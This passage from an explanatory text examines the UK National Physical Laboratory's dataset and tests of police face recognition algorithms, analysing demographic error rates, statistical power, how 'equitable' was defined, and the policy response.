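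In the meantime, the organization can let members of the group choose to have a human decide, have staff check every rejection, or postpone using the system on them. The right choice depends on how much harm an undetected failure could do. A music recommender can reasonably launch while its performance for a group is still uncertain, but a system that decides who gets a hospital bed needs a safeguard for that group from the first day.

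## A dataset examined from end to end: the UK police face recognition tests

The Equitability Study Dataset is a collection of photographs and videos for testing how well police face recognition works for different groups. The National Physical Laboratory, a British measurement institute, collected it in July and August 2022 for London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. The laboratory has since used it to test algorithms from four companies. One test showed that the software British police use to search their national database produced far more false matches for photographs of Black women than for those of any other group. The laboratory released enough detail for outsiders to check most of its decisions.

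### What the dataset contains

According to Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, the adult volunteers came through agencies that supply acting extras, and the under-18s were police cadets. Volunteers stated their own ethnicity, gender and age, and the laboratory used these answers even when they contradicted an agency's records. They also agreed to the use of their images in later tests of police face recognition. The later reports count 401 people, aged 12 to 76:

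| Ethnicity | Women and girls | Men and boys |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53 | 45 |
| Black | 60 | 51 |
| White | 82 | 86 |
| Mixed and Other | 8 | 16 |

(The 2023 report gives a total of 405, though its cells add up to 403.)

There are four types of photograph:

| Type | Images | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Custody-style | 684 | Indoors, even light, gray background, neutral expression, facing the camera |
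| Police phone | 1,135 | Indoors and outdoors, retaken if blurred or if the eyes were closed |
| Digital camera | 1,080 | Indoors and outdoors, uncontrolled light and background, no flash |
| Selfie | 1,015 | Indoors and outdoors, any pose or expression |

Everyone appears in all four types except one person, who has no selfie. This is close to a crossed design, so differences between the types can't explain much of a gap between groups.

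The volunteers' photographs are mixed with about 180,000 "filler" images, custody photographs of about 116,000 people from Metropolitan Police records. The fillers include about 30,000 images for each gender in each of the three main ethnic groups. Some volunteers might have had a custody photograph among the fillers, and a correct match to it would have counted as an error. Mansfield's team checked six suspiciously high scores and removed four people from the filler set.

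The volunteers also walked past police cameras on five days of live face recognition in London and Cardiff, usually ten times each. The videos record almost 4,000 of these walks.

### How the tests work

In the tests on still images, the software compares a volunteer's photograph with the whole reference database and scores the similarity of each pair. Database images that score above a threshold become candidate matches. In 3,513 searches, the database included another photograph of the same person, and the true positive rate is the share of these searches that found it. In 3,914 searches, the laboratory left that photograph out, so any candidate was wrong. The false positive rate is the share of these searches that produced at least one candidate.

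Raising the threshold reduces false positives but also misses more true matches.

### The Cognitec results

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers the Cognitec algorithm, which police forces across the UK use to search the Police National Database. Without a threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The false positive rates depended heavily on the threshold and on whose photograph the laboratory searched with:

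| Threshold | True positives, everyone | False positives, White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At 0.80, the rate for Black men was only 0.4%, so the 5.5% for Black people as a whole describes neither the men nor the women.

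A threshold of 0.90 removed the false positives, but the proportion of people the algorithm found still differed by ethnic group: 97.9% of Asian people, 91.3% of White people and 86.9% of Black people.

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, hasn't named the threshold police use. But according to its *Summary* (2025), the police setting returned a true match in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's table, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, the range where the gaps are large.

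The test can't explain the gaps. The laboratory reports results by ethnicity, gender and age but not by skin tone, hairstyle or glasses.

### Three other algorithms

Mansfield's 2023 report covers NEC's NeoFace, which ranked the right person first in every search on the still images. On the live video, 33 volunteers set off false alerts at a low threshold of 0.56. Twenty-two of them were Black, although Black volunteers made only 29% of the walks. Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.60 or above, where only six or seven people set off false alerts.

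The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports tests of Cognitec's intended replacement on the same still images. The highest score for an incorrect match was 3,051 and the lowest for a correct one was 3,981, so any threshold between those scores gave no errors for any group.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used the same volunteers and filler images, but this time with the live video. At a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, the system recognized 89% of volunteers as they walked past.

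Each company has its own scoring scale, so it is fairer to compare the algorithms at thresholds where their overall false positive rates are similar:

| Group | Cognitec (0.80) | Idemia (2,212) | Corsight (40, video) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| White | 0.04% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 2.4% | 3.3% |
| Black | 5.5% | 2.4% | 7.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% | 10.2% |
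| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% | 3.1% |

Black women have the highest rate in all three columns, but Idemia's gaps are much smaller, and the laboratory did not find them statistically significant at this threshold. The Idemia and Corsight settings are unsuitable for deployment and are useful only because they produce enough errors to compare.

The gaps in true positive rates vary by system. At strict thresholds, Cognitec correctly identified 83.0% of Black men and 90.1% of Black women, while Idemia correctly identified 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women.

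### Are 401 people enough?

The laboratory defends its group size of 401 by pointing out that a smaller group would have had less power to reveal differences. That was easily enough people to detect the largest gaps, but for the smaller ones, the number of photographs makes the dataset look more precise than it is.

The 9.9% false positive rate for Black women has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 15%. The laboratory doesn't publish a design effect (the loss of precision from repeated data on the same people), but its figures allow a rough estimate. If Black women supplied the average number of photographs:

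searches = 60 × (3,914 ÷ 401) ≈ 586

standard error if independent = √( 0.099 × 0.901 ÷ 586 ) ≈ 1.234 points

design effect ≈ (2.6 ÷ 1.234)² ≈ 4.4

The 586 searches therefore give about as much information as 132 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.4 between searches for the same woman. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of photographs of these 60 women would give only as much information as about 150 independent searches. A few people are prone to false matches. In the NEC test, one volunteer's photographs scored unusually high against five different people in the filler set, and Mansfield could not find out why.

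The laboratory correctly treated people, not searches, as the data points and calculated a rate for each person, as it explains in the Corsight report. Treating the searches as independent would have made the interval less than half as wide.

The laboratory's standard errors are less helpful where there were no errors. For White men at 0.80, it gives a false positive rate of 0.0% with a standard error of 0.0%, which makes the estimate look more certain than it is. The same caution applies to Idemia's perfect results. It had no false positives among Black women, but with an effective sample size of 132, the true rate could be as high as about 2.3%. However, Idemia's overall false positive rate fell from 5% at a threshold of 2,010 to 1% at 2,343 and zero at 3,052, so at 3,500 the true rate on photographs like these is probably far below 2.3%.

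### When "not significant" counts as "equitable"

In the 2025 reports, the laboratory considers a system equitable if it meets any of three conditions: performance doesn't vary between groups, the variation isn't statistically significant, or the variation has no real consequences for the people affected. The second condition is a mistake, because a system can meet it more easily when the dataset is smaller.

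Take Cognitec's true positive rates at 0.90. The gap between Black women and Black men is 7.1 points, with a p-value of 0.051. That is just above the usual 0.05 cutoff, so the gap counts as not significant. The standard errors are 2.1 and 2.9 points, which gives:

minimum detectable difference = 2.80 × √( 2.1² + 2.9² ) ≈ 10 points

If the true gap were 7 points, a study of this size would fail to detect it about half the time. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about zero to 14 points, and the data would fail an equivalence test with any margin below about 13 points. An evaluator should therefore report the gap as unresolved. Detecting a 5-point gap reliably would take about four times as many people, or roughly 240 Black women and 205 Black men.

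Cognitec's false positives at 0.85 are another example. The laboratory found no significant differences between groups, so this setting would pass too. But the published rates imply about nine false positives in total, about seven of them from photographs of Black women, which made up about 15% of the searches. The sample is too small to tell whether the software produces more false positives for Black women in general or whether one or two unusual women caused all seven.

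The choice of statistical test also affects the conclusion. For Cognitec, the laboratory compared women with men separately within each ethnic group. For Idemia, it first tested all six groups together, which gave a p-value of 0.068 for false positives at a threshold of 2,010. The false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.6% for Black men. Comparing just those two groups, as in the Cognitec report, gives a p-value of roughly 0.03. Testing all the groups first is a reasonable way to avoid mistaking chance differences for real ones, but the laboratory should have used the same procedure for both companies.

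There is a case for the laboratory's approach, since chance produces small differences even in a fair system and nobody can demand identical results. The laboratory also chose not to correct for multiple tests, which makes it easier for a gap to count as significant. The main finding doesn't depend on that choice, because the ethnic differences in Cognitec's false positives have a p-value below 0.001. But the difference in true positives between White and Black people (p = 0.033) would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the three ethnic comparisons.

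The Corsight report has a better rule, which requires any statistically significant variation to be inconsequential as well. It cites guidance from the College of Policing that the false positive rate should be below 1 in 1,000 in most deployments. But the laboratory still passes a system when the variation isn't statistically significant, and at a threshold of 55 it based that finding on very little data. Only three volunteers set off the seven false alerts, and according to the published rates, one Black woman caused five of them.

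The laboratory ran that test with 180,000 reference images and scaled the results down to realistic watchlists. For a watchlist of 18,000, the rate for Black women is about 1 in 1,200, just inside the guidance. A second volunteer like that woman would have doubled it to 1 in 600. For a watchlist of 1,800, the rate is about 1 in 12,000, so the verdict is much more secure. At a threshold of 50, there were 21 alerts and the differences were significant. The laboratory judged the system not equitable at that threshold for the larger watchlist.

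The later reports cite parts 1 and 2 of the ISO/IEC standard on biometric testing. Part 10, described earlier, would have required the laboratory to state in advance how large a difference it needed to detect.

### Who and what the dataset leaves out

Police usually search with images from security cameras, phones, doorbells or social media. The test images are far better. The faces are large and in focus, and the photographers generally took another picture if the first was unsatisfactory. Mansfield argues that a comparison between groups needs images of consistent quality, and acknowledges that accuracy may be lower on worse ones. This is a good reason to hold quality constant in one part of a test, but that part can't show whether poor images reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others. Mansfield suggests degrading the existing photographs in a controlled way. That would take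 little work, but blurring a good photograph may not reproduce how a dark-skinned face looks on a security camera at night.

The laboratory photographed each volunteer over one or two days, so the software never had to match a face that had aged. Mansfield defends this on practical grounds, because projects are short and volunteers are hard to keep. Some people in the filler set have custody photographs from different dates, which could be used to test aging separately.

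In the Cognitec test, staff looked again at 28 images with odd results and could mark the position of the eyes by hand. This is realistic, because police operators can do it too. But an operator who has a blurred image and doesn't know the right answer may not notice that anything is wrong. The laboratory also doesn't break the 28 images down by group.

The laboratory photographed 24 people from the Mixed and Other categories but reported no separate results for them. It preferred larger numbers in the three biggest groups, which is sensible on a fixed budget. Yet Mixed and Other together make up about 5% of the population of England and Wales, compared with 4% for Black people. The laboratory could have listed both categories in its reports as unresolved, with their counts. The "Asian" category is also very broad, and its 98 people include both South Asian and Chinese volunteers.

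**Children on other days.** All the under-18s attended on July 16, the busiest of the five days of live video, so age, height and crowding are confounded. In the NEC test, the system recognized 84% of volunteers under 21 and 90% of older ones. On July 16, it recognized 77% of people shorter than 170 cm and 91% of taller people, probably because others blocked the camera's view of the shorter people. The police had offered the cadets for one deployment only, and including children was better than leaving them out. The laboratory had recorded height and crowd density, so it could at least identify the problem. Splitting the cadets between a busy day and a quiet one would have largely avoided it.

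A similar problem affects ethnicity in the Corsight test. More Black volunteers came on July 28 than on other days, and recognition was best that day, at 93%, against 84% on the worst day. The laboratory acknowledges that this contributed to the differences between groups. The uneven attendance may have made the system look better for Black people than it is. Neither problem affects the still images.

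### Who would be wrongly listed

In a search of the national database, a false match harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect, not the unknown person in the photograph. Most wrong candidates belong to the same group as the person in the photograph, so who is at risk depends partly on whom the police search for.

The laboratory therefore reweighted its Cognitec searches to match each group's share of the census population, and then its share of police arrests. The table shows each group's share of the searches and of the wrong candidates ranked first, at a threshold of 0.70. The search shares in the arrest weighting come from the arrest counts the laboratory cites.

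| Group | Equal searches: wrongly listed | Census: searches | Census: wrongly listed | Arrests: searches | Arrests: wrongly listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 20% | 5% | 17% | 1% | 4% |
| Asian men | 19% | 5% | 15% | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 37% | 2% | 15% | 1% | 9% |
| Black men | 12% | 2% | 5% | 9% | 16% |
| White women | 8% | 43% | 33% | 13% | 14% |
| White men | 4% | 43% | 16% | 69% | 29% |

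The laboratory concludes that the mix of people searched for can matter more than bias in the algorithm, which is true of the totals. When that mix matches arrests, White men become the largest group of wrongly listed people, and the share of searches that wrongly put a Black woman first falls from about 13% to about 1%. But Black women are still wrongly listed about nine times as often as their share of searches would suggest, and White men less than half as often. Reweighting the searches changes how many people in each group are affected, but it doesn't make the algorithm fairer.

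The laboratory reweighted the searches but kept the balanced database. The real database has about 19 million images, over 100 times as many. If its demographic mix matches that of the arrests, it holds about 190,000 images of Black women, six times as many as the test database, and about 13 million of White men, more than 400 times as many. At the same threshold, false positives would become more common for everyone, and the increase could be proportionally larger for White men. The balanced database is the right choice for comparing the groups on equal terms, but tests on it don't measure the error rates of real searches. For live recognition with NEC's software, Mansfield did scale the results to the size and mix of typical police watchlists.

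Arrests may also be a poor guide to whom the police search for. According to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, ethnic minorities made up 24% of the people whose faces South Wales officers scanned by phone in 2025, compared with 11% of those arrested in the area and 7% of its population. These figures cover only 271 people and a different use of the technology, but they show why a reweighting needs records of actual searches.

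### What government and police did next

The Home Office released the Cognitec and Idemia reports on December 4, 2025. It said in its defense that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every candidate, and that officers must find other evidence before they act. The police reissued their training and guidance. The Home Office announced that it had bought a new algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to investigate.

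The ICO, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing that nobody had told it about the bias earlier. The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, said police had used the technology without adequate safeguards.

Some officials had known for much longer. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that Home Office tests in 2022 found more false positives among women than men. Briefly's summary of the investigation adds that police leaders learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024, and that forces successfully lobbied to keep the biased system after complaining that another version produced fewer potential suspects. A higher threshold has the same drawback, because it removes correct candidates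 along with incorrect ones.

The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police paused its live face recognition deployments after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias.

In November 2026, the government announced plans for a law on police face recognition, a watchdog that could seek court orders against forces, and mandatory independent testing for bias. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office describes the new algorithm for searching stored images as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias" and promises it to forces from 2027. If this is the Idemia algorithm, as the earlier reports indicate, the claim goes well beyond the evidence. The test found no errors at a well-chosen threshold on good, recent photographs of 401 people.

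The inspectorate published its findings a week later. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which also relays reporting from The Guardian, some investigators didn't know that a match isn't evidence, and some did too little checking before acting on one. Inspectors also found that users had searched with blurred images and images containing several faces. The laboratory's tests deliberately excluded human review and used almost no images that poor. Before the new algorithm goes into use, the Home Office could run it on images from real cases where the police have since confirmed the person's identity, with officers reviewing the candidate matches as they normally would.
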